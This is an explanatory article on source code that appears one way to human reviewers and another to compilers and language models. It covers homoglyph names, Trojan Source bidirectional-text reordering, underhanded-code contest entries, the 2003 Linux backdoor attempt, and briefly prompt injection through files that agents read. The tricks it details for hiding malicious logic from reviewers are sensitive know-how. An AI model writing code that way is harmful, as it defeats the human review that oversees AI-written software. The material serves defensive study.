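# Code that means one thing to a human reviewer and another to a language model

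## How can one source file have several meanings?

Source code is the text in which people write computer programs. Programmers read it on a screen. A compiler translates it into instructions for a processor, while an interpreter runs it directly; the two behave alike for most of this subject, so "compiler" here covers both. Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, now read and write source code too. Each of these readers gets the same file in a different form, and they can interpret it differently. A reviewer may approve a line that does something other than what it appears to do, or skip a sentence that a model then treats as an instruction. Reading code before accepting it is one of the main ways people keep control over software, including software that AI systems write, so it matters how far they can rely on what they see.

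Source code was long said to have two readers. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) still describes two, a human who recovers what the program means and a machine that carries it out. Other papers divide the text itself along the same line. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls the two channels algorithmic and explanatory, while *NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to turn awkward code into normal-looking code, calls them formal and natural. Compilers use the formal channel, people rely heavily on names and comments, and a language model receives both channels in a single stream.

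### One line, four forms

Here is a line of Python, a common programming language:

```
cat = "Tom"  # the family pet
```

The word `cat` is an identifier, a name that the programmer chose for a value. `"Tom"` is a string literal, text between quotation marks that the program handles as data. Everything from the `#` on is a comment, a note for other people.

On disk the line is a row of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 usually written as two hexadecimal digits. The word `cat` is 63 61 74. Software first converts the bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode, the common standard for text, assigns to characters. An encoding defines this conversion, and nearly everyone uses UTF-8. It uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit or common punctuation mark, and two to four for anything else. The example line has 29 characters, all of them one-byte, so it takes up 29 bytes. The code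 points convert back into exactly the same bytes, so this step loses nothing. According to *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's manual, Python reads program text as code points, assumes UTF-8 unless the file declares another encoding, and stops with an error if the bytes do not decode.

Displaying the file on a screen loses more information. *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson's paper on code that displays misleadingly, lists the steps: the software decodes the bytes, looks up the characters, applies any control characters (which affect layout and have no shape of their own), and draws a shape, or glyph, from the chosen font. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, strictly separates characters from glyphs because they do not match one to one. The letters "f" and "i" may share one joined glyph, and an Arabic letter changes its glyph with its place in the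 word. A person reading the screen therefore sees colours and a typeface that the file never contained, but cannot see the code point behind each shape, any character without a shape, or sometimes the order in which the file stores the text, so nobody can reconstruct the file with certainty from the display. Two people may also see the same file differently, since the standard does not require different programs to draw the same plain text alike.

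The compiler works from the code points, not from how the text looks on screen. It splits them into units such as names, operators and literals, then applies the grammar of the language. (Programmers also call these units tokens, but they are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The compiler discards comments at this stage. Python's manual for version 2 states: "Comments are ignored by the syntax; they are not tokens." The language's designers made that rule so that people could write explanations without altering the program. Changing "the family pet" to "the family car" in a comment doesn't affect how the program runs. One small exception is that a comment in the first two lines of a Python file can declare the file's encoding.

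The compiler preserves string literals character by character but uses names only as labels. It has to match two occurrences of `cat` to the same value, but the fact that a cat is an animal doesn't affect the result. If a programmer consistently changed the name to `x7`, an ordinary program would behave the same but be harder for a human to understand.

Before a language model processes the text, another program, called a tokenizer, cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. OpenAI's *tiktoken*, the published tokenizer for its models, uses byte pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and builds a vocabulary by joining neighbours that often occur together, so common words and parts of words become single tokens. The word "encoding", for example, often splits into "encod" and "ing". A token averages about four bytes, so the example line would be seven or eight tokens,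 though code with a lot of punctuation can need more.

OpenAI describes its tokenizer's conversion as reversible and lossless, so every character of the line reaches the model in some form, including the comment and any characters that are invisible on a screen. Other companies' tokenizers may differ, and an application can clean up text before it is tokenized. A model can also fail to interpret a character it receives.

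A compiler discards comments, but a language model computes its output from the whole sequence, so the name `cat`, the string `"Tom"` and the comment "the family pet" can all affect the result. This usually helps, as it does here, where only the comment explains who Tom is.

### Two words that look the same

The Latin alphabet and the Cyrillic alphabet, which Russian and Ukrainian use, both have a small letter that looks like "a". Most fonts draw them identically. Characters that look the same but have different code points are homoglyphs, and swapping one for the other gives two versions of a three-letter word:

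| Word | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, with Latin "a" | U+0063 U+0061 U+0074 | 63 61 74 |
| cаt, with Cyrillic "а" | U+0063 U+0430 U+0074 | 63 D0 B0 74 |

The "U+" notation gives the code point in hexadecimal. UnicodeFYI's *LATIN SMALL LETTER A vs CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER A* lists the two letters as 97 and 1072 in decimal. When a program checks whether the two words are equal, it compares these numbers, not the letters' shapes. The first letters match but the second letters don't, so the program treats the words as different, however they look on screen. Both words have three characters, but one takes three bytes and the other four.

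Unicode normalization merges some variants of a character. Python applies it to identifiers, so `xⁿ`, with a raised n, and plain `xn` name the same variable, as Viktorin (2021) shows in *Unicode-related Security Considerations for Python*. Normalization does not merge the two cats, because the Cyrillic letter has no simpler form to decompose into, according to Codepoints' *U+0430 Cyrillic Small Letter A*. Viktorin gives the example of `scope`, which Python treats as a different name when its "o" is Cyrillic.

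Unicode deliberately gives letters of different scripts separate code points, even when they look alike. One reason is that the capitals of Latin "b", Greek "β" and Cyrillic "в" often look identical, and software needs separate code points to convert each to the correct lowercase letter.

Trouble can also arise without an attacker. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) describes a programmer who wants to define a class called `HTTPОтвет` (the second half is Russian for "response"). The programmer switches keyboards one letter too late and types a Latin "O" instead of a Cyrillic one. Later uses of the name, typed correctly, fail to compile, and the programmer can't see why by reading the code because the two letters look the same.

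Look-alike characters are so common that nobody has a full list. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, counted 143,859 characters in the March 2020 version of Unicode. The Unicode Consortium's database of confusable text contained 4,666 single characters that they could display, in 1,313 groups of look-alikes. Their image-recognition model flagged another 8,452 possible look-alikes that were not in the database. They checked only a random sample of these by eye and concluded that some were probably real, so the 8,452 are candidates rather than confirmed look-alikes.

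A lossless tokenizer has to give the two versions of "cat" different token sequences, because it must be able to turn each sequence back into the right bytes. The ordinary English word is probably a single token, and the mixed version probably breaks into several. So the model, like the compiler, receives different input for two words that look the same to a person.

### Reviewers, agents and the files they read

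In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. The change usually arrives with a description in a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, reviewers work mainly from a diff, which shows what the change adds and removes, as GitHub's *Pull requests* explains. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises them to go through one file at a time, comment on particular changes, and then approve the whole or ask for corrections. Reviewers approve a rendering of the change, but the project takes in the stored file.

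The author of the change may be a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps. Monperrus analysed 29,260 records of such agents at work and found that about one line of code in four was a probe, meaning code that the agent runs to find something out, such as what a web service returns. Agents often run a probe once and never save it, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request will not see it.

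Coding agents also look for guidance in a project's instruction files, which are written mainly for a model to read. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its website. It is kept separate from the README, which introduces the project to people, so that build steps, tests and conventions for agents don't clutter the README. An agent automatically reads the nearest AGENTS.md in the project's folders, and a large project can have many. OpenAI's main project had 88 at the time of writing.

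Instruction files work because a model can act on text it finds in a project. Prompt injection exploits the same ability: an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The two differ in who wrote the text and whether the user wanted the model to follow it.

### Display, understanding, influence

Readings of a file can diverge in three ways, and they need different remedies.

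In a *difference of display*, the screen shows something other than what the file contains. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a short C function that appears to set every number in a rectangular table to zero. It has two loops, one inside the other, and both seem to count with a variable called `i`. The inner loop's counter is actually the Cyrillic letter "і", which a reviewer can't distinguish on screen from the Latin "i" that the outer loop uses. The instruction that writes the zeros uses the Latin letter, so the function clears only the diagonal of the table.

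In a *difference of understanding*, all the code is visible, so a better editor would not help, but one reader, human or model, misjudges what it does. Many people read the Python condition `if a or b == "yes"` as they would English, to mean that either `a` or `b` is "yes". Python actually tests whether `a` counts as true by itself or `b` equals "yes". Any non-empty text counts as true, so the condition holds even when `a` is "no". Beginners write such lines by accident, and entrants in underhanded-code contests write subtler ones on purpose.

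A *difference of influence* occurs when text that a person passes over, and that does nothing when the program runs, changes what a model concludes or does. For example, a sample file on the AGENTS.md site includes an instruction to run a style check and tests before every commit (a saved set of changes). Someone reviewing the program could reasonably skim that line, and the finished program would run the same without it. An agent that reads it will try to run the checks and fix whatever fails before finishing its task, which is a harmless effect and the kind the format exists to produce.

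Most of the older literature on deceptive code compares only human reviewers with compilers. Boucher and Anderson describe text that the two understand differently, and Viktorin describes names that look the same to humans but that Python treats as different. A language model is a third reader, and it does not reliably interpret code as the compiler does. With homoglyphs, the model at least receives the character differences that the compiler uses to tell names apart. With an instruction file, its interpretation can differ from both the compiler's and the reviewer's, because it can act on words that the compiler never processes and the reviewer skipped.

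A language model can also have trouble with the same code that confuses people, even though the compiler handles it without difficulty. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) examined "atoms of confusion", small code patterns that tend to mislead programmers. The study measured a model's perplexity, which is high where the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. For example, a token with a predicted chance of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50. Perplexity rose sharply at the confusing patterns, and it rose in line with electrical brain responses that the researchers recorded as programmers' eyes settled on the code.

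This likeness may be limited. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tried to extend it from single spots to whole snippets. Average, median and peak perplexity did not reliably track how hard people found the code. Some of the sharpest spikes came from names, separators and tokenization artifacts, and the results varied considerably across models and tokenizers. Perplexity is also a rough proxy for misreading, since a model can assign a token a low probability and still work out correctly what the line does.

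## How can fully visible code mislead a careful reviewer?

A reviewer can see all the code and still misjudge what it does. Underhanded code is harmful code deliberately written to look innocent and readable. Most public examples come from programming contests, but one of the earliest was a real attempt to get such code into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

### One equals sign in the Linux kernel

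Kernel developers write mostly in C, where `x == 0` tests whether `x` is zero and `x = 0` sets `x` to zero. Either can appear inside a condition, and typing one instead of the other is a common mistake.

On 5 November 2003, Larry McVoy, whose company BitMover hosted the Linux kernel's source code, told the kernel mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* that someone had directly altered a copy of the code. The change added two lines to wait4, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. In *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that an expert reading casually would see a routine check that returns an error when a program calls the function in a forbidden way. A very careful expert would notice "= 0" near the end of the condition, where such code normally has "== 0". The single equals sign set the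 ID of the user running the program to 0 instead of checking whether it was 0, which made that user root, the account that may do anything on the machine.

Two other rules of C made the line's effect hard to notice. C evaluates the second half of an "and" condition only when the first half is true, so nothing changed for programs that used the function normally. An assignment also has a value, here zero, which C counts as false, so the whole condition failed and the program never reached the error that the lines seemed intended to produce.

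An automatic check found the change, not a person reading the code. BitMover kept the main copy in its own system, BitKeeper, and exported a second copy for developers who preferred another tool, CVS. McVoy explained later that day that an automatic job regularly compared checksums, short numbers computed from the contents of files, between the public CVS copy and BitMover's own. This time they didn't match. The new entries in the file's history also lacked the usual pointer to an approved change. In his first message, McVoy called the matter "not a big deal" and didn't say what the new lines did. Another developer asked to see them out of curiosity. Ten minutes after McVoy posted them, someone replied that they looked odd, and fifteen minutes after that, Chad Kitching had worked out what they were for. McVoy replied that he had missed it.

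The people who spotted it were looking at two isolated lines that they knew someone had slipped in, so their speed is weak evidence of what they would have caught in an ordinary patch. Developers also disagreed about how close the attempt had come. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, saw no way for the lines to reach an official release, because the developers who merged changes directly didn't use the CVS copy, and someone would read through any changes to core files sent by email. McVoy thought a CVS user could have sent in a patch that carried the lines along. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, worried that someone might email such a change under a trusted name, disguised as a bug fix. The only check left would then have been a read-through, which underhanded code is written to pass.

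### Contests in innocent-looking code

In *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, the computer scientist Douglas Jones argued that because voting machine manufacturers kept their code private, a few examiners working in private would have to catch changes as subtle as the attempted Linux backdoor. A year later, a programmer named Daniel Horn held a contest on vote counting.

*The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004) asked for a program that appears to count votes for Kerry, Bush, Nader and others correctly but favours one candidate. The program could miscount all the time or only on election day, 2 November. Programs that miscounted only on election day had to count correctly in a test on 1 November. The judges then picked the program that looked most correct and ran it, and it won if it miscounted. Horn gave bonus points if the total number of votes was still right, since an auditor would notice a wrong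 total first.

Scott Craver, one of Horn's entrants, started the Underhanded C Contest at Binghamton University in 2005. It ran until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. The first task was covert fingerprinting, or secretly marking a program's output so that someone can trace it, according to Schneier's *Underhanded C Contest* (2005). Later tasks included blacking out parts of a picture (2008), routing airline luggage (2009) and writing surveillance code for a social network so that it accidentally tips off the people being watched (2014). In 2015 entrants wrote a function to help inspectors verify nuclear warheads by comparing two sets of scanner readings. Linus Åkesson won $1,000 for his entry, according to The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* (2016).

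In *2014 Winners*, Craver (2015) described the main goal of the Underhanded C Contest as source code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers". The 2009 rules, set out in *The 2009 challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2009), gave more points to programs that were short and readable, that misbehaved on any computer, or that looked unsuspicious under syntax colouring, the editor feature that shows comments, names and text in different colours.

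An entry also always scored higher if the fault, once found, was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". A reviewer may catch such a flaw and still have no evidence against its author. Ten years after the Linux case, for example, a commenter on Felten's post still suggested that a trusted developer had simply made the change at four in the morning and skipped the approval process. Others replied that nobody would make that mistake and also break into a server to save it.

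*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, lists other contests. A JavaScript contest in 2015 drew 34 valid entries. A contest in underhanded cryptography ran from 2014 to 2018, and many of its winners relied on weaknesses that only a specialist would recognise. A contest for the Rust language apparently never published an entry.

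The Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest began in 2017. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Many entrants gave something they had defined themselves the name of a built-in feature, such as `now`, so that a reader who knew Solidity well would assume the usual meaning. Entries also commonly relied on the fact that money can arrive in a contract without running the function that is supposed to record it. Solidity's developers used the entries to find weak spots in the language, then changed the language and its compiler, though they said the second problem was tricky to fix through the language.

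### Three winning programs

The 2008 Underhanded C Contest asked for programs that blacked out rectangles in a picture but let someone recover part of what was underneath. *This year's challenge* (2008) reports more than 100 entries, a record, many of which used one of a few standard approaches. Some scrambled the hidden area with random numbers that an insider could reproduce, and others left a copy of the original at the end of the file.

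John Meacham won with 55 lines that did neither. The program works on a picture format that stores brightness as ordinary text, typically with 0 for black and 255 for full brightness. It copies the file character by character, but inside the rectangle it replaces every digit with 0, so 255 becomes 000 and 7 becomes 0. A reader will correctly take both to mean zero, and any image viewer will draw solid black. But the file still shows how many digits each number had, which is enough to tell dark ink from white paper in a scan of a printed page.

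Each line of Meacham's program does what it appears to do, and none relies on a trick of the programming language. The reader misunderstands the word "removed". Someone who tests the program by looking at the result will also find nothing wrong.

In the 2009 luggage task, check-in clerks could type free text into a comment field, and the right text had to make the program misroute a bag. Sam Blackburn's winning entry has a filter that replaces swear words in these comments with censored versions. It reads them from a neat list of pairs, and one comma is missing at the end of a line. The same thing can happen in Python:

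```
colours = ["red", "green"
           "blue"]
```

A list with "red", "green" and "blue" on separate lines looks as if it has three items, but if the comma after "green" is missing, it has two, "red" and "greenblue". Python and C join adjacent string literals that have no comma between them, which is useful for breaking a long string over several lines. Most people don't check the punctuation of a list when the layout shows where each item ends, and in many other places a missing comma would stop the program from compiling.

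In Blackburn's program, the missing comma makes the filter replace "damn" with nine characters instead of four. The longer text overruns the comment field into the next item in memory, a marker that controls whether the program deletes the record. The record is deleted, and the bag does not go where it should. An annoyed clerk can trigger this by typing "damn" in a comment, and can plausibly say afterwards that nobody told them what it would do.

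The fault in Åkesson's 2015 entry for the warhead inspectors is harder to see because no single file contains it. According to an explanation by Elaine Ou that Wheeler quotes, C already has a number type called `float_t`, which by default takes four bytes. One file of the program redefines the name to mean a more precise eight-byte type, with a comment about the desired precision. Another file lacks that line, so it uses the four-byte type. When the first file passes its list of readings to the second, the program reads each eight-byte number as two four-byte numbers, and every other value comes out as zero. A reviewer who sees the same type name in both files will reasonably assume it means the same type, as it normally does.

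### What the entries have in common

Wheeler cites an article that found the first Underhanded C Contest "dominated by a small number of tricks". Entrants wrote past the end of a stretch of memory, as Blackburn did later, or swapped "=" and "==". Programmers often make these mistakes by accident, so a deliberate one can pass for an accident, but tools for finding ordinary bugs also have some chance of catching it.

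Many entries rely on characters or names that look nearly the same. Several of the vote counters use the letter "l" in place of the digit 1. A runner-up in 2009 wrote `'0'`, the digit, where C needs `'\0'`, which marks the end of a string. As a result, any comment that begins with a zero could make a record vanish from the output. The author surrounded the error with needless comparisons in the same pattern, which the judges thought both fooled the eye and made the author look like an amateur. In 2014 one entrant defined a limit called `LOGON_NAME_MAX` but later used `LOGIN_NAME_MAX`, which the system defines with a different value.

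Experience with other languages can make a reviewer more likely to misread code. Wheeler describes a Python example that uses `//`, which starts a comment in C, Java and JavaScript but divides numbers in Python. A reader who knows those other languages may skip the rest of the line. Wheeler opened the file in an editor with syntax colouring and didn't notice the difference in colour.

Karen Pease, the winner in 2014, used the difference between a function and a macro. A function call evaluates its argument once and passes the result to the function. A macro is shorthand that the compiler first replaces with its full text, copying in the argument wherever the definition uses it. A common test for leap years looks like a function but is a macro that uses the year three times. If the argument also writes an entry to a log, the program may write that entry three times. In Pease's program, the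 extra entries overran a small area of memory. As a result, the program set the account-creation date of anyone under surveillance to zero, and the user could see that date. Craver needed eight steps to explain this.

Pease put all this in audit-logging code, and other authors chose an error check or a debugging routine. Reviewers tend to see such code as dull and well-meant, and the judges gave extra points for the spite of hiding something there. Comments can also make a reader less careful. The organiser of the JavaScript contest found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. The organiser also admired entries that explained an odd line with a link to a well-known question-and-answer site for programmers, because honest code often has such links.

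Finally, the harmful behaviour rarely appears in a test. The Linux line needed an unusual pair of options, and the behaviour of the vote counters in one category depended on the date. The judges of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest said on its website that they wanted a fault that could happen under realistic circumstances but almost never by accident. They mostly passed over entries that needed contrived conditions.

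### How much simple checks would have caught

Wheeler took the published vote counters from Horn's contest and asked whether a few low-effort countermeasures would expose them. One program contained no attack, which left 40. The harmful lines were hard to find. For four entries, including the one without an attack, the organiser's explanation was wrong, misleading or didn't match the code. Wheeler concluded that the problem can be hard to find even for someone who knows the code is malicious and has a hint about why.

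Most of the 40 entries used familiar tricks. Nine misused macros, seven confused letters with digits, five read or wrote outside their memory, two hid code inside what looked like a comment, and two swapped "=" and "==". Wheeler then chose five countermeasures, partly based on this list. The table is based on his verdicts on individual entries. More than one countermeasure would have caught some entries, so the last column counts those that only one would have caught.

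| Countermeasure | Entries caught | Caught by this check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings, with many options switched on | 15 | 7 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 | 5 |
| A ban on the names "l" and "O" | 8 | 6 |
| A tool that watches memory use while the program runs | 5 | 2 |
| Syntax colouring, plus reformatting so that no code can follow a comment on the same line | 2 | 1 |
| At least one of the five | 30 of 40 | |

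A thirty-first entry should have triggered a compiler warning about misleading indentation, but a compiler bug prevented it, and Wheeler reported the bug. He judged that six of the other nine would make a reviewer suspicious anyway, for example because they used very odd constructions or a strange amount of repetition.

Of the remaining three, one appears to clear a whole table but uses the size of a different, smaller table. Another treats a list of large numbers as a list of small ones. The last is supposed to accept both "n" and "N" as a vote for Nader, but its condition checks for "n" twice. Wheeler thought that new compiler warnings could catch all or most of these errors, and the doubled "n" looks easy for a machine to detect, though a person can miss it.

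The result of 30 in 40 is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Wheeler ran only the compiler on the programs, and it caught 15. He judged from the code what the other four countermeasures would do, and half of the 30 depend on that judgement alone. He also picked the checks after studying the entries. He acknowledged that people might call this unfair but said he only wanted to show that simple, general checks can often work. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show how well the five checks would work on programs he had not seen.

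Wheeler also did not measure how often honest code would trigger false alarms. Many of the programs triggered warnings about unrelated mistakes, but he counted only warnings that pointed directly at the harmful line. A reviewer who does not know which line is harmful would have to check every warning.

Attackers can also adapt their code to avoid compiler warnings. Horn's rules allowed versions of the compiler up to 3.4, and Wheeler used version 7.5, so the entrants had no chance to avoid its newer warnings. Two vote counters used "=" in place of "==", and the compiler flagged both because it warns about an assignment inside a condition unless the assignment has an extra pair of parentheses. Szepe (2003), in a reply on the kernel mailing list, pointed out that the Linux line already had those parentheses. The language requires them in that position, so they may not have been a deliberate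 precaution, but because of them the real attack would not have triggered the warning that exposed both contest entries.

People and tools seem to be fooled by different programs. Horn's judges gave their two winners 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10, but the compiler flagged both. The three entries that escaped every check, and that Wheeler did not find suspicious, scored 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. These scores are only a rough measure of how well a program fooled human readers, because the judges also rewarded creativity and plausible totals.

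Wheeler also noticed that the flaws became easier to find with practice, and he suggested training reviewers on such samples. But he cautioned that the entries were sorted from hardest to easiest, which may partly explain the improvement.

### Why the contests give no detection rate

The contests show that underhanded code can get past reviewers in short programs and in several languages, but they don't show how often it does.

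The published entries are a selected sample, because contest websites mostly show the best ones. The Underhanded C Contest's full set isn't easy to obtain, and Wheeler, who asked for it, had not received it when he published. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 100 or more programs from 2008 were clumsy, though the judges' comments suggest that some were. In 2014, according to Craver, several people simply inserted a typo.

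The judges also expect every program to contain something harmful, and the entrants usually explain it. This probably makes them harder to fool than a real reviewer, who has no particular reason to suspect a change and may have dozens more to read. On the other hand, a contest entry is usually a complete program written from scratch around its flaw. An attacker who has to fit a change into an existing project has less freedom, and colleagues may ask why the change is needed at all. These differences have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the contests which is larger.

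Measuring how often reviewers are misled would require an experiment in which they read both clean and tampered code without knowing which is which. Researchers have since run studies with planted flaws, but the contests provide something closer to anecdotes. In 2014 Craver, an expert who knew there was a fault to find, spent some time staring at an "extremely short and readable" program by Domenico Andriole and couldn't find the bug. It depended on a function that Andriole had left out, which a comment near the top says downloads the user's profile picture. A user who can observe requests for that picture will see the download and know that someone is watching.

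### Would a language model find the flaw?

Some of these tricks should work less well on a language model than on a person, because the model receives "l" and "1", or "=" and "==", as different characters. But the model still has to work out that the difference matters, and programs like Meacham's or Andriole's contain no suspicious characters.

No study published up to late 2026 seems to measure how many of the flaws in the contest entries language models find. The results of such a study would also be hard to interpret. The best-known entries have been online with explanations for ten to twenty years, so models have very likely seen both in training and could name the flaws from memory. Researchers would need new or thoroughly rewritten entries.

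The closest test uses compiled programs, available only as processor instructions, instead of source code. In *Introducing BinaryAudit*, published in early 2026, the software company Quesma asked AI agents to find backdoors (hidden means of access) in these programs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized programs 49% of the time. Most of the models also often reported backdoors in clean programs.

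It's hard to say what this implies for source code. Compiling removes comments and usually many names, which makes a program harder to follow but also removes much of what underhanded authors use to reassure a reader. Newer models may well do better. Quesma's test has one clear advantage over the contests because it includes clean programs and so can measure false alarms.

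## How can a screen show different code from what the file contains?

A careful reviewer has some chance of finding the flaw in an underhanded program, because all of its code is on the screen. That chance shrinks when the screen shows a different program from the one in the file. Boucher and Anderson showed how to do this deliberately in their Trojan Source paper. The two Cambridge researchers began warning software makers in July 2021 and disclosed the problem publicly about three months later.

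### Text that runs in two directions

English runs left to right, while Arabic and Hebrew run right to left. A file stores text in the order it is read, so software that displays a sentence in both English and Hebrew has to work out which way each part runs. Unicode's standard procedure for this, the Bidirectional Algorithm, mostly determines direction from the letters, but some cases are ambiguous, such as a question mark between a Hebrew title and the English words after it. For these, Unicode provides bidirectional control characters, which let a writer set the direction of a stretch of text.

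The controls also work on text with no Arabic or Hebrew in it. In Boucher and Anderson's example, the file stores the letters "a b c" between a control that starts right-to-left text and one that ends it. The screen shows "c b a", but a program that reads the file without displaying it still gets "a b c".

The controls can be nested to move a whole block as one unit while its letters keep their normal order. This avoids backwards English words, which would give the trick away at once. In a second example, the file stores "a b c" before "d e f", and the screen shows "d e f a b c". If the blocks are words or pieces of code, an author can make a line display as almost any rearrangement of itself, but the effect stops at the end of the line.

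### How the controls get past a compiler

Compilers generally don't carry out display instructions. If a direction control appears in the middle of ordinary code, the compiler usually treats it as an invalid character and stops with an error. But most languages allow nearly any character in comments and string literals, so a direction control there causes no error.

The compiler uses the stored order of characters to find where a comment ends. The Bidirectional Algorithm reorders text for display without regard to comment boundaries, so control characters inside a comment can make it appear to end earlier or later than it does. The rearranged line must also look like sensible code, or a reviewer would notice that something was wrong. Boucher and Anderson compare the result to an anagram, with one program displayed as another. They published three forms of the trick.

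*Commenting-out* makes a comment look like working code. The authors' website, Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, has an example in C, shown here without the control characters:

```
On the screen:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
In the file:    /* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */
```

C ignores everything between `/*` and `*/`. On the screen, the comment ends before the condition, so the next line seems to run only for administrators. In the file, the condition is inside the comment, so the compiler discards it and the program prints "You are an admin." for everyone.

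An *early return* does the opposite and makes a working command look like part of a comment. The paper's example is a Python function that withdraws money from a bank account. It begins with a note describing the function, and on screen the word "return", which ends a function immediately, looks like part of that note. In the file, "return" comes after the note and is a real command, so the function stops before it subtracts anything. A reader expects Alice's balance to fall from 100 to 50, but it stays at 100.

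With a *stretched string*, text that appears to come after a string is really inside it. In one example, a JavaScript program appears to check whether someone's access level is "user", followed by a harmless comment. The comment is actually within the quotation marks, so the program compares the access level with a longer string, finds no match, and prints the administrator's message even for an ordinary user. The paper notes that an invisible character or a homoglyph inside the string would have the same effect more simply.

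An attacker could put such a line in a pull request, in a library that other projects use, or in a sample answer on a programming forum. The forum answer would work because the controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers and editors. Tests gave the same results with files stored under a Chinese and an Israeli text standard instead of UTF-8, so the problem isn't limited to one encoding.

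### Twelve languages and thirteen displays

Boucher and Anderson wrote small demonstration programs in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity. Reordering worked in all twelve. Of the 36 combinations of language and form, 26 displayed as code in the language's usual style. The other ten worked but looked slightly odd. In C, for instance, reversing the mark that closes a comment turns `*/` into `/*`, so an early return must be written in an unusual way to hide this. Only Solidity's compiler already had any defence, and it rejected some of the direction controls but accepted others that could still reorder the code.

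In October 2021 the authors also checked how ten code editors and three code-hosting sites displayed such files on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux. Not every editor runs on all three systems.

| Program or site | How it displayed reordered code |
|---|---|
| VS Code, Atom | Misleading on all three systems |
| Emacs | Misleading on Windows and Ubuntu; underscores on macOS |
| Eclipse | Misleading on macOS and Ubuntu; garbled on Windows |
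| Visual Studio | Misleading on macOS; garbled on Windows |
| Xcode | Misleading on macOS |
| Sublime Text, Notepad++, IntelliJ, Vim | Not misleading on any system tested |
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | Misleading in Chrome, Firefox and Edge; wrong order in Safari |

Six of the ten editors and all three sites, where much code review takes place, could show a reviewer code that differed from the file's contents. Two colleagues could have seen different code in the same file if one opened it in VS Code and the other in Vim. GitHub, VS Code and several others have since changed how they display these characters.

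Syntax colouring gave mixed results as a warning sign, depending on the editor and the form of the attack. The cursor also tends to jump when someone moves through a reordered line with the arrow keys. The researchers doubted that most developers would notice odd colours, let alone investigate them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on reviewers. Their experiments establish only what the software displays, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people are fooled.

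### Two functions called sayHello

Homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike, can mislead a reader without any reordering. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names both look like `sayHello`. The one spelled with a Latin "H" prints a greeting, and the one spelled with a Cyrillic "Н" prints a goodbye. When a later line calls `sayHello`, a reader can't tell which of the two will run.

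Substituting the Cyrillic letter worked in ten of the twelve languages, all except assembly language and Solidity. In C and C++, the result depended on the compiler, since the GNU compilers rejected the letter and Apple's accepted it. Rust's compiler built the program but warned that the name mixed confusable letters from different scripts. Displays offered even less protection than they had against reordering, because nearly every editor drew the two letters alike, including the four that had shown some sign of the direction controls.

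The paper also suggests a more harmful case than printing a goodbye. Many programs have a function such as `hashPassword`, which scrambles a password before the program stores it. A function with a look-alike name, imported from a shared library, could send the original password to an attacker and still return the correct result, so the program would pass its usual tests.

Invisible characters in function names mostly failed, though they should have been even more effective, since two names that differ only by an invisible character look the same in any font that draws nothing for it. Nearly every compiler stopped with an error, but Apple's only gave a warning, and SQL and the zsh command shell accepted the names. The likely reason for the errors is that languages that allow international names have little reason to accept a character nobody can see, whereas they have to accept Cyrillic letters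 because Russian speakers may want them.

Comments and strings are again more permissive. After the paper came out, contributors to open-source projects suggested a variant in which an invisible character splits the mark that closes a comment. The comment seems to end but doesn't, so the code below it never runs.

### What a search of a billion commits found

Boucher and Anderson also wanted to know whether anyone was already using reordering. GitHub searched the public code commits it received from January to mid-October 2021. It looked for direction controls opened inside a comment or string and never closed. Properly closed controls matter less because they can't rearrange code outside the comment or string.

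Of more than a billion commits, 7,444 matched, or fewer than one in 134,000. They led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October 2021, and 98.8% of the results were harmless. These included file paths with a stray control at the front, badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and templates for translated messages. The authors suspected that programming tools had inserted most of these controls automatically.

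If the percentage refers to files, the remaining 1.2% is about 25 of them. They included a test case for Slither, a tool that checks smart contracts for this trick, and some JavaScript that used the controls to make itself harder to read. Others were programs for disguising file names, an older use of the controls that makes a dangerous email attachment look like a harmless type of file. In two cases, people who had been confidentially warned about the technique were trying it out in public before the agreed date.

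A match was therefore weak evidence of an attack. About one in 80 involved anything like the technique, and the paper describes no case in which someone had used it to get harmful code past a reviewer. Scanning for matches could still be useful, because they would be rare enough for someone to check each one easily. At the rate GitHub found, a project with 10,000 commits would average 0.07 matches in its whole history.

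The 98.8% figure also comes from a time when few people knew about the attack. At least one person had described something like a stretched string in Go's public issue tracker, but no fix followed. Once attackers know of a method, more of the matches may be real attacks.

Volunteers from the Rust project searched everything ever submitted to crates.io, the language's package registry, and found no sign of exploitation there either. Neither result rules out attacks in private code, and GitHub's search was not designed to find homoglyphs or the ordinary invisible characters that criminals later used.

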